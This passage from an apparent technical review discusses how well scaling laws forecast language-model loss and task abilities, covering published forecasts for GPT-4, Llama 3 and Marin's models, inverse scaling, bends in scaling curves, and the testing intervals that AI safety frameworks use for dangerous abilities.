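R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. They found this curve more stable than a power law. Their fits generally leave out the first 1,500 or so GPU-hours. They measure the pass rate on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so a good fit doesn't show that the model will improve on a different kind of task.

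According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the research behind the curve used over 400,000 GPU-hours. It also reports that when a model trained on mathematics and code together, the curve kept its shape for each subject. A large mixture-of-experts model overtook an 8-billion-parameter model after using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute, so each model needs its own fitted curve.

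An independent check suggests that predictions are reliable only a short way beyond the fitted compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line in log C. On average, both accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the fitted part of the runs. Predictions were reliable up to twice the fitted compute in mathematics and for average scores, but varied more in coding and planning, where training was noisier. The two formulas differ in whether performance levels off, which usually happens only late in a run, at more compute than most researchers can afford.

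A hypothetical training run shows why predicting with a lead of two is much easier than with a lead of eight. Suppose a developer has measured the pass rate at 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours.

| Curve | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 70% | 38.0% | 43.3% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 65.6% |
| Ceiling of 90% | 38.1% | 43.1% | 50.1% | 58.6% | 74.8% |
| Straight line in log C | 36.7% | 43.3% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 70.0% |

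The two S-shaped curves start from a pass rate of 30%, while the straight line has no starting level. The S-shaped curves agree to within 0.2 points on everything the developer has measured. They are 2 points apart at 20,000 GPU-hours and 9 points apart at 80,000. The early part of a run hardly constrains the ceiling, for the same reason that weak models' results don't show the height of the curve from loss to score.

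The difficulty is worse for an ability at chance, since reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. If a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 tries and gets 16 attempts at each problem, only about one problem in 600 produces a success. The pass rate could stay near zero for a long time before it climbs. Sampling repeatedly before the run at least shows whether there are any successes to start from.

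### When the target score is still at chance

On some tasks, weak models can help rank datasets only once they are trained with enough compute. In DataDecide, models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target ranked the datasets well on ARC-Easy. On HellaSwag, Social IQa and WinoGrande, decision accuracy stayed flat up to a certain amount of compute, then rose. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, decision accuracy exceeded a trivial level only for checkpoints of the target runs themselves. A developer who sees no difference between two datasets on such a task therefore can't conclude that there will be none with more compute.

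When an early checkpoint gives a usable proxy, it can show that one recipe is ahead of another. Using the proxy to predict an emergence point requires some models that already have the ability, as with the observational law. Zhang and colleagues could calculate relevance only because 17 chat models already had T-Eval scores. For an ability that no model has yet shown, there would be nothing to correlate the candidate tasks with. Fine-tuning the checkpoints avoids this problem if enough training examples exist.

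A rising proxy may also reflect something other than the ability. Magnusson and colleagues found that, at small scales, the total probability a model gives to all the answer options, right and wrong, ranked datasets about as well as the probability it gives to the right answer alone. They suggest that this total reflects whether the model was trained on the subject, which differs from whether it can tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

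## Developers' published predictions and how they turned out

Most of the tests described so far are backtests on fairly small models. A developer about to start its largest run has no results at that scale to check a forecast against, and can't afford to repeat the run if the forecast is wrong. A few developers have published forecasts they made before such a run, and the best known are OpenAI's for GPT-4.

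### The loss forecast for GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported forecasts of the model's loss and of its score on some programming problems. The loss forecast was based on models that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and the coding forecast on models that used at most 1/1,000. Later papers cite a factor of either 10,000 or 1,000. OpenAI's own summary mentions only the factor of 1,000, which holds for both forecasts.

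For the loss, OpenAI fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is compute, b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. The small models followed the same training method as GPT-4. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main run began and used none of that run's results. It measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data.

On the published plot, GPT-4's final loss lies almost exactly on the predicted curve, which is impressive for such a long extrapolation, though OpenAI gave no error figure. The forecast covers only one kind of text and doesn't convert into a score on any task.

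### The coding forecast for GPT-4

For coding, OpenAI used HumanEval and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate:

−mean(log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

This is the task law from repeated sampling, with compute in place of parameters, applied to a group of problems. Suppose the left-hand side is 4.0 for a model with 1/100,000 of the target's compute and 2.0 for one with 1/1,000. Each hundredfold increase in compute halves it, so the target should reach 0.71, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 49%. If the second measurement were 1.9 instead, the forecast would be 54%. Forecasting across a thousandfold gap in compute is therefore manageable if the small models' pass rates are accurate and the law holds.

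The average of the logarithms converts reliably into a benchmark score only if the problems have similar pass rates, which is also why Xu and colleagues cluster questions.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and divided the rest into six buckets based on how well smaller models did on them. It registered its forecasts before training ended, using only information from before training began. These were advance predictions, as was Hu and colleagues' much shorter-range forecast for their 2.4-billion-parameter model.

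The published plot covers only the third-easiest bucket, which has 23 problems and where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reported that the forecasts for the other five buckets were almost as accurate, with one main exception: GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest bucket. OpenAI didn't explain the miss. It may have happened because the formula has no ceiling, so it pushes the predicted pass rate on easy problems towards 100%, while a real model still occasionally fails because of an ambiguous instruction or a careless mistake. Xu and colleagues' formula also did worse without its ceiling term.

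For predicting emergence, OpenAI's choice of problems matters more than the accuracy of its forecast. OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model in it had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. Some of those models might have scored zero on some of these problems in an ordinary test with one attempt per problem, so the forecast could cover abilities that such a test would miss. But it couldn't cover problems that the small models never solved, and it left out the 15 hardest problems, where a new ability would have been most visible.

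### The reversal on Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI also gave the Hindsight Neglect task as an example of an ability that it considered hard to predict. The task comes from a competition to find tests on which larger models do worse. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given its expected value. In the prompt's solved examples, good bets always win and bad bets always lose, but in the test question a good bet loses or a bad bet wins.

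For example, someone takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20, and wins. The expected value is −$88, so taking the bet was a mistake despite the win. A model that has learned from the examples to judge only by the outcome will answer that it was the right decision. Such a model gets every test question wrong, while random guessing gets half of them right.

Accuracy fell with size among OpenAI's earlier models, but GPT-4 answered nearly all the questions correctly. A plausible explanation is that the smallest models answer at random, larger ones follow the misleading pattern, and GPT-4 could interpret the question correctly. Wu and Lo suggest that distractors play a similar role in the U-shaped curves they found on hard questions.

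Any formula that can only rise or only fall would have extended the downward trend and missed the reversal. A parabola can turn upward, but the falling scores don't show where it should turn. The comparison also mixes model generations, so part of the reversal may come from changes in training rather than scale.

### What outsiders can't check

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training compute, data or training method. Its plots show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and it didn't publish the fitted constants or say which HumanEval problems were in each bucket. Outsiders therefore can't refit the curves or see how much the forecast depends on a single small model. They also can't check OpenAI's claims about the five buckets it didn't plot or about when it finalized the forecasts.

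OpenAI wrote that it planned to register forecasts for a range of abilities before future large training runs and hoped this would become common practice. The GPT-4 results don't show how many other forecasts OpenAI tried or how those turned out.

### Llama 3 and ARC Challenge

Meta disclosed much more about Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the small models had 40 million to 16 billion parameters, and their training runs used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. The flagship model, with 405 billion parameters, used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 3,800 times as much as the largest of the small runs.

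Meta first used these runs to choose the flagship's size. At each compute budget it trained models of several sizes, fitted a parabola to their losses and took the lowest point as the best size. It then fitted a power law to the number of training tokens at those lowest points:

tokens = 0.29 × C^0.53

Meta reports that extrapolating this law gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The printed constants give only about 10.5 trillion tokens, or at most 14.3 trillion after allowing for rounding. With 10.5 trillion tokens, the same compute would train a model with about 600 billion parameters. The discrepancy probably mattered little, because the parabolas flatten as compute grows, so a model somewhat off the best size performs nearly as well. It shows how much a small change in an exponent can alter a forecast made for 3,800 times the compute of the largest experiment.

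Meta forecast benchmark results in two stages. It first fitted a straight line relating training compute to the loss on the correct answers, using only the small runs, and then fitted a sigmoid relating that loss to accuracy. The sigmoid fit also included the Llama 2 models, although they were trained on different data and used a different tokenizer. The largest Llama 2 model used about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, within a factor of 45 of the target model's compute, so only the loss forecast extrapolated across a factor of 3,800 in compute.

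Meta showed the result for one benchmark, ARC Challenge, where the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the flagship model's accuracy. It gives no number for the gap in the text. Meta says the method can be used before pretraining starts, but doesn't say that it made this forecast before knowing the result, so it is safer to treat the forecast as a backtest.

ARC Challenge is also a fairly easy benchmark to predict. Small models already beat chance on it, so their scores show how accuracy begins to rise with the likelihood of the right answer, and the Llama 2 scores show the rest of the curve. The 405-billion-parameter model scored over 95%, close to the top of the sigmoid, where a sizeable error in the predicted loss hardly changes the predicted accuracy. This may be why Meta did well at such a long lead, while Bhagia and colleagues, with leads of 80 and 200, missed by 10 to 11 points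 on the same benchmark.

When no model has shown an ability yet, developers have no scores from which to learn how likelihood converts into accuracy.

Llama 3 also had a small-model result that didn't carry over to its largest model. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K and MATH training sets during the final phase, when the learning rate was falling, and its scores on held-out problems improved by 24.0% and 6.4%, respectively. The improvement was negligible for the 405-billion-parameter model, so adding the smaller model's gain to the larger model's forecast would have made the predicted score too high.

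### Marin's public forecasts

The most open recent forecasts come from Marin, a project at Open Athena that publishes its code, data and training logs while its models are still training. Its Delphi suite contains models trained with the same recipe on compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The model card for Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* reports that a preregistered forecast came within 0.2% of the largest run's final loss. That run had 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens, and used about 300 times as much compute as the largest model used to make the forecast.

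Because the runs are public, others can check how much the predictions depended on the fitting method. *Meta Models* (2026) used 81 runs of up to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the average loss of seven larger runs on Paloma, a collection of many kinds of text for measuring language-model loss. Three of the larger runs used 10²¹ FLOP, three used 10²² and one used 10²³.

| Forecast | Mean error over the seven runs (nats) |
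|---|---|
| Hoffmann formula corrected by TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables | 0.009 |
| Marin's own earlier forecast | 0.018 |
| XGBoost, a method based on decision trees | 0.128 |
| Hoffmann formula alone | 0.149 |

Under the Llama 2 scaling law used earlier, an error of 0.149 nats corresponds to roughly a factor of three in compute, so a developer who fit a standard formula to the same 81 runs could have made a bad forecast. The corrected formula did best on average, but its error grew from 0.005 nats at 10²¹ FLOP to 0.032 nats at 10²³ FLOP.

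Marin's result looks a little lucky too. Its 0.2% error on the largest run is about 0.005 nats, for a loss of between 2 and 3 nats. If both sources refer to the same forecast and the same loss, its average error on the six smaller runs must have been about 0.02 nats, four times as large. That is still small, and probably a better guide to how accurate the method will be next time.

*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) studies how many different scaling laws fit the same runs. It had to use losses that Open Athena had read off the graphs in Meta's report.

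Marin has since forecast the loss of mixture-of-experts models. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives a forecast of 2.252 nats for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. According to the summary published with his post, the actual loss was lower. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that the loss was within 1% of the forecast, so the error was at most 0.023 nats.

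Hall also reports that this recipe was in theory 6.7 times as efficient as Delphi's. If models with equal loss have equal scores, an ability that appears at 10²¹ FLOP under the Delphi recipe would appear at about 1.5 × 10²⁰ under the new one. A forecaster outside the company who knew the training compute but not the recipe could therefore be wrong by much more than a 1% error in the loss would cause.

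Marin's largest model so far has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Training it on 18 trillion tokens took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, estimated from the parameter and token counts, which is 25 times as much as the 129-billion-parameter model took. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of the model's Paloma score while the run was under way, and Hall wrote in early September that the run was in line with predictions.

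*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that pretraining finished on 5 November. Its plot of the training loss marks an update to the data mixture, a second data phase and two increases in the length of text the model processes at once. Each of these changes can affect the loss independently of scale, so judging the forecast fairly requires knowing which of them it included.

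Companies also use such laws without announcing a forecast, mainly to choose between designs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a ladder of models at a fixed number of tokens per active parameter. The team fits L = AC^(−α) + E to the current design and solves it for C at the loss a new design reaches:

C = (A / (L − E))^(1/α)

A new design's efficiency gain is the compute the old design would need to match its performance, divided by the compute used to train the new design. A gain of 1.2 means that the old design would need 20% more compute. Microsoft AI tests changes at several sizes because the benefit of a new design or dataset often shrinks as compute grows. Most of its architecture tests use 100 to 200 tokens per parameter, while its main runs typically use 500 to 1,000, so the conclusions have to hold for much longer training as well as for larger models.

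### Forecasting task scores from Delphi

Marin also tried to forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. Scores in the Delphi suite stay near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, and the largest run used for the fit took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so all the runs in the fit were at or near chance. This makes the test closer to emergence prediction than Meta's, although the emergence point was at only about three times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

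The forecast starts from a continuous metric that improves even in these weak models. The metric is the log-probability of each option for multiple-choice tasks and the loss per byte for tasks with written answers. Marin extrapolates it to higher compute, then converts it into a task score using a sigmoid fitted to models from other developers. Those models already have the abilities, so their results show where scores start to rise and how steeply, which can't be estimated from Delphi's flat scores.

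The method can work only for an ability that is new to the developer but not to the field. It also assumes, much as the observational law does, that a Delphi model and an outside model with the same metric value have the same score.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested this kind of forecast on the Delphi models, as a baseline for its own method, which uses versions of a benchmark that include hints. The sigmoid fitted well when stronger reference models were available. But when the researchers held out enough of the larger Delphi models, the curve from compute to loss per byte became inaccurate, and so did the predicted scores.

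This reverses the usual worry that loss is easy to forecast but hard to convert into a score. Marin's 0.2% error was for loss on broad text, which averages over many documents. Loss on a single benchmark covers far less text, so its curve may be harder to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* also found that loss per byte tracked compute much less closely in families of post-trained models, the kind most people use.

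### Testing intervals in safety frameworks

In safety frameworks, developers set out when they will test for dangerous abilities and how they will respond. The early frameworks scheduled tests at fixed increases in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as additional compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for testing at every doubling. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from the same year, called for testing at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for every sixfold increase. All three companies have since rewritten these documents.

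The intervals between tests are much smaller than the gaps in compute across which developers have successfully predicted loss. A company that tested after every fourfold increase in compute would test about seven times between the largest model OpenAI used to fit its loss forecast and GPT-4. But a loss forecast can't replace those tests, and neither can the GPT-4 coding forecast, which covered problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve.

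In backtests, Snell and colleagues successfully predicted abilities that models didn't yet show up to a 4.3-fold increase in compute ahead. If a developer tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and the method works as well on dangerous abilities as it did on MMLU, each test could therefore just about give warning of abilities that might appear by the next. A sixfold interval would be too long. Anthropic's policy also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that its tests should give warning while a model still had a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. Predictions from the emergence law haven't been shown to work that far ahead, although a company can also get early warning by testing for easier versions of the dangerous task.

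Effective compute is hard to track. Marin's 129-billion-parameter model used about as much compute as the largest Delphi model, but its theoretical 6.7-fold gain in efficiency would have been enough to trigger a new test under all three original rules. Testing a model during training, before the learning rate falls, also understates what a finished model with the same compute could do.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. To make this estimate, they have to forecast their own compute as well as the ability. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a forecast made with a quarter of the effective compute needed for the ability would give about seven months' notice, and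 one made with a thousandth would give three years.

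## When fits of task performance fail

All these forecasts assume that scores follow the fitted curve, but researchers have often tested their curves on tasks whose scores already followed a regular trend. Gadre and colleagues had results for 46 tasks but forecast the average score on only 17. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how many of the 46 follow a regular trend.

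They compared each task's score with the model's loss L on held-out text and looked for the curve

score = a × exp(cL) + b

where a, b and c are constants. This is Gadre and colleagues' own formula, written for the score instead of the error rate. When it holds, a plot of the score against exp(cL) is a straight line, so Lourie and colleagues call the trend linear. It held closely for 18 tasks, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

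- Inverse: the score falls as the loss improves.
- Nonmonotonic: the score changes direction.
- Noisy: the score improves, but the points scatter widely.
- Trendless: the score has no clear relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: the score stays low, then rises along an S-shaped curve.

They give no numerical cutoff for a close fit, so another researcher might move some tasks from one group to another.

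### Changing the validation text or the test

The loss in this formula depends on the text used to measure it. Gadre and colleagues had trained models on several collections of web text, including C4 and RedPajama. Lourie and colleagues compared the C4 models with the RedPajama models at equal loss, measuring loss first on C4 and then on a collection of computer code. CoQA, in the second row, tests whether a model can answer a series of questions about a passage.

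| Task | Better models at equal loss on C4 | Better models at equal loss on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No difference | Those trained on C4 |
| CoQA | Those trained on RedPajama | Those trained on C4 |

The reversal probably occurs because RedPajama includes code and C4 has very little. A model trained on C4 has to be generally fairly strong before it predicts code as well as a RedPajama model does, so at equal loss on code it scores higher on English tasks. The models' scores and training compute are the same in both columns, so the reversal matters for forecasts that state an emergence point as a loss or use loss to compare datasets.

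Lourie and colleagues also compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of the DataDecide models on ten tasks common to both. The trends clearly differed on three of them. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results but improved smoothly in DataDecide. BoolQ scores showed a visible trend in Gadre and colleagues' results but not in DataDecide, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses. MMLU scores rose in both, but the trends differed in shape and noise.

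The two projects' test software differed in the number of answer options for CommonsenseQA, the number of solved examples in the prompt, and whether the model chose from a list or completed a text. The models' architectures differed too, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. Mistakes can also distort a trend. The software that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their experiments marked wrong answers as correct for Social IQa, and Lourie and colleagues left that task out.

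### How much the 39% says about prediction

A task outside the 39% may still be predictable. Lourie et al. count S-shaped curves as failures because they are hard to extrapolate, but Bhagia et al. and Ruan et al. made useful forecasts with such curves once part of the rise was visible. The direct accuracy law is also S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

Even the tasks in the 39% may not be predictable. Lourie and colleagues sorted the curves by shape and did not test whether a fit to the smaller models would forecast the scores of the larger ones. A formula can fit a finished curve well and still predict the second half badly when it is fitted only to the first.

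The percentage also depends on the range of models. These had 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and a task on which all of them score at chance would look trendless even if scores started to rise at 10 billion. On BoolQ, for example, the trend is visible only over a wider range of losses. With only 46 tasks, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%, even if the tasks were a random sample of benchmarks, which they aren't.

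Still, someone who picks an established benchmark without looking at its scores and fits a simple curve to models of these sizes should expect the curve to be wrong more often than not. Lourie and colleagues describe this as a finding about current practice and acknowledge that better measurement could improve it.

### Holding the training data fixed

One reply is that much of the irregularity comes from comparing models trained on different data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints. They related each model's loss on general text to its task loss, meaning its loss on the correct answers to nine multiple-choice benchmarks, and fitted

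task loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that training on the given data can reach on the text and on the task. K and κ are fitted constants.

They then changed one part of the training setup at a time. Using different training data shifted the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from one dataset, The Pile, shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer made little difference when they measured loss per byte. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, an architecture without attention, also had little effect, as did changing the model size, context length and optimiser settings.

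A developer who changes the training data between the small runs and the large one can predict the large model's loss on general text perfectly and still mispredict its performance on a task. Suppose the small models' task loss is 0.9 × (text loss − 0.6) + 0.5, with both losses in bits per byte, and the new data changes this to 0.7 × (text loss − 0.6) + 0.45. At a text loss of 0.8, the large model's task loss is then 0.59 instead of the predicted 0.68. On the curve that Bhagia and colleagues fitted for MMLU, this corresponds to a score of 66% instead of 58%.

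Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, not accuracy. On ARC Challenge, their formula described the Mamba models' task loss well even though these models never beat chance. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an early signal, but predicting accuracy from loss remains as uncertain as before, because accuracy also depends on the wrong options. The formula's errors were also larger at high losses, mostly for checkpoints from early in training, and models that haven't acquired an ability tend to have high losses.

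### How far to trust very small models

Fits may also be bad because the small models were poorly trained. Lourie and Cho, two of the researchers behind the 39% figure, examined this possibility with colleagues in a later, more hopeful paper, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). They trained several thousand models with 4 to 268 million parameters on one collection of educational web text, choosing the learning rate, the batch size and five other settings at random for each model. They fitted the usual loss curve, with one term for parameters and one for tokens, to the best results at 4 to 34 million parameters, then used it to predict the best loss at larger sizes.

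The number of settings tried mattered most. With four combinations per size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit. A law appeared with 64 combinations but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it extrapolated accurately. After the full search, the typical error at 67, 134 and 268 million parameters was between 0.003 and 0.005 bits per character. The longest of these forecasts had a lead of about 64.

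Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law. Lowering the learning rate at the end of each run cut the squared error of the forecast by 98%, but the law was still recognisable without it.

Small models need this much searching because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Lourie and colleagues describe this through γ, the number of independent directions in which changing the settings matters. Ignoring random noise, the gap between the best of M random tries and the true optimum shrinks in proportion to

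M^(−2/γ)

In the experiments, γ dropped to about 1 as models grew. If 100 tries are enough when γ is 2, the same gap takes about 14 tries when γ is 1 and about 860 when γ is 3.

#### How a small error grows

Lourie and colleagues also calculate what a badly measured loss does to a forecast. They use a power law without a floor, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If K models determine the line and one of them has a loss that is off by a small percentage, the forecast shifts by h times that percentage, with

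h = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u − ū)/S

Here u is the logarithm of that model's size, ū is the average over the K models, u* is the logarithm of the target's size, and S is the sum of the squared distances from the average. For fits to the four sizes in the experiment, this gives the following values of h:

| Model with the error | Forecast for 67 million parameters | Forecast for 268 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
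| 4 million | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| 8 million | 0 | −0.2 |
| 17 million | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 34 million | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Poor tuning always makes a model's loss too high, but the resulting forecast for a larger model can be too high or too low. If the 34-million-parameter model's loss is 1% too high, the forecast loss for 268 million parameters is 1.6% too high. If the 4-million-parameter model's loss is 1% too high instead, the fitted line is too steep and the forecast is 1.1% too low. The smallest models are the hardest to tune, so a hasty experiment will probably overestimate how much scale reduces loss.

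Real loss curves have a floor, but it is hard to estimate from small models. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the fitted curves agreed near the data but had very different floors, so their predictions diverged at large scale.

#### What the paper recommends

The paper recommends small runs for choosing between model designs. A developer should search hundreds of settings at the smallest sizes, where runs take little compute, and far fewer at larger ones. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 with 4 million. A few widely spaced sizes are better than many close together, and one of them should stay out of the fit. The developer should then check four things:

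1. Do the best losses from the random search follow the distribution that theory predicts near an optimum? If not, the search probably missed it.
2. Do larger models become less sensitive to their settings?
3. Do models with equal loss have equal task scores?
4. Does the loss curve fitted to the smaller sizes predict the size left out?

Lourie and colleagues tried this on an old question, whether a transformer's normalisation layers (which keep its internal numbers in a stable range) belong before or after each main processing step. They fitted the curves at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Models with the layers before each step were easier to tune and had lower losses over the range tested. Far beyond that range, the prediction depended on what was assumed about the lowest loss each design could reach. Placing the layers after each step eventually gave lower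 losses if each design had its own floor, but not if both shared one. They chose to place the layers before each step, which worked better near the data and is today's standard. This was a reasonable backtest, but the answer was already known.

They also derive how many runs to make at each size for a given compute budget. The best plan gives most of the compute to a few runs of the largest model in the fit, because error at that size affects the forecast most. They haven't yet tested the plan.

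The paper is less useful for predicting emergence than its optimism about small models suggests. It forecasts loss and accepts the earlier finding that performance on most tasks doesn't follow a simple curve. It argues that a design with a better loss curve will reach any ability with less compute, even if nobody knows at what loss the ability appears. This holds only if the training data stays the same. The check that models with equal loss get equal scores also needs tasks on which tiny models do better than guessing, such as ARC-Easy, because on a harder task they would all score the same whatever their loss.

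### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Careful tuning doesn't help when the trend is in the wrong direction. The Inverse Scaling Prize, the contest that produced Hindsight Neglect, offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report such trends on the 11 winning datasets in *Inverse Scaling* and attribute them partly to flaws in training objectives and data.

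A task called Redefine shows how this happens. The prompt tells the model to view numbers as text and not to calculate, then asks for the first digit of 998+109. The right answer is 9. A model that has learned to add is more likely than one that can't to answer 1, because the sum is 1,107.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested four sizes of PaLM on the same 11 tasks. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance still fell with scale on only four tasks, including Redefine. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout. A forecaster who had extended the contest's downward trends would have predicted the wrong direction for most of the tasks.

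Wei and colleagues attribute the U-shapes to distractors, much as Wu and Lo do, but they call this explanation speculative and didn't test it. They also point out that the largest model often did no better than the smallest, so a U-shape doesn't mean success.

With one solved example in the prompt, performance no longer kept falling with scale on any of the four remaining tasks. It became U-shaped on three and flat on Redefine. A forecast made for one prompt can therefore fail for another, even when the question and the models stay the same.

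Inverse trends can also go unnoticed in a benchmark whose average improves. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 115 of 1,485 questions from five benchmarks. The share ranged from 3.9% in the science part of MMLU to 11.3% in BoolQ. On those 115 questions, models with up to 10 billion parameters averaged 66% and larger ones 42%. Choosing questions because small models did better on them exaggerates the gap, since some of those results are luck. Wu and Lo's sorting by difficulty has the same weakness.

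### A bend beyond the fitted range

A curve that rises steadily through every fitted model can still change slope later. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula for such curves. With one bend it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is a loss or error rate and x is the scale. The limit that y approaches is a, and b sets the height of the curve. On logarithmic axes, c₀ is the slope before the bend, c₁ is the change in slope, d is the scale at which the bend occurs, and f sets how gradual it is. Each further bend adds another factor in brackets. For a task that starts at chance, c₀ is zero.

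An ordinary power law can only rise or only fall, and on linear axes it can't go from flat to steep. A broken power law adds a factor that lets the curve bend. In a comparison of five formulas, it gave the best extrapolation on 75% of language tasks and 69% of image tasks, but in most of these tests the fitted points already lay around the bend. When all the fitted points are at scales far below the bend, the added factor is almost exactly 1, so the data contain almost no information about the bend's location or direction.

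A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer measures a pass rate by repeated sampling at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, and the results exactly follow

−log(pass rate) = 12 × (C/10²⁰)^(−0.2)

The table extends this curve once without a bend and twice with a bend at 3 × 10²² FLOP (f = 0.2), where the exponent changes from 0.2 to 0.4 in one case and 0.1 in the other. The emergence point here is the compute at which the pass rate reaches 10%.

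| Curve | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 10²² | 10²⁴ | Emergence point (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress speeds up | 0.0006% | 0.05% | 0.84% | 39% | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| No bend | 0.0006% | 0.05% | 0.84% | 15% | 3.8 × 10²³ |
| Progress slows down | 0.0006% | 0.05% | 0.84% | 6.7% | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |

At 10²² FLOP, the three pass rates differ by only about a thousandth of a percentage point, which is too small to detect with any realistic number of samples. Yet the highest emergence point is 46 times the lowest. The top row resembles the accelerated emergence that Hu and colleagues found on some tasks.

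A forecaster could give a range of curves instead of a single one. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most existing methods produce only a single estimate and proposes a Bayesian alternative. A range would at least show the uncertainty, but when the data contain no evidence about a bend, the width of the range comes from the forecaster's assumptions about how common bends are.

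### Chance differences between training runs

Even a forecaster who knew the right curve would have to account for differences between runs of the same recipe. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* provides the most detailed evidence. In its experiments with Qwen2.5 and MMLU, runs split into successful and unsuccessful clusters. In another experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size.

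Models with one or two layers failed on the longer sums. At three layers, some runs succeeded, but most still failed. The share of successful runs then rose gradually as the networks grew. The most common result changed from failure to success only at a larger size, so someone training one model per size would usually see a sudden jump there.

The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer, but pretraining loss in their language-model experiments varied smoothly between seeds, with no sign of two groups. A forecast of the loss therefore can't show which group a run will join. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints reduces noise within a run, but it can't move a failed run into the successful group.

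For an ability like this, the emergence point is a distribution. In the invented example below, a developer trains one model at each size. The middle column is the chance that a run of that size acquires the ability, and the last column is that chance multiplied by the probability that all smaller models failed to acquire it.

| Parameters | Chance of success in one run | Chance that the first success comes at this size |
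|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5% | 5% |
| 2 billion | 20% | 19% |
| 4 billion | 50% | 38% |
| 8 billion | 80% | 30% |
| 16 billion | 95% | 7% |

A forecaster who knew the exact values in the middle column would predict 4 billion parameters and be right only 38% of the time. The first success could easily come at 2 or 8 billion instead. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, the 8-billion model takes 16 times as much compute as the 2-billion model. That gap is several times the longest lead that Snell and colleagues achieved on tasks where models still performed at chance.

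It is unclear how often large models behave this way. The addition networks were tiny, and the Qwen2.5 experiments retrained models after resetting their last layer instead of starting from scratch. A benchmark that covers many separate skills may also average out much of the luck.

Many small training runs could still give an earlier warning than one. In the addition task, a few seeds succeeded at model sizes where most failed, so a forecaster could estimate the success rate at several small sizes and extend that trend. This takes many runs, because at a 5% success rate, ten runs have a 60% chance of all failing. Below the smallest size that can learn the task, every run fails, so the success rate gives no warning.
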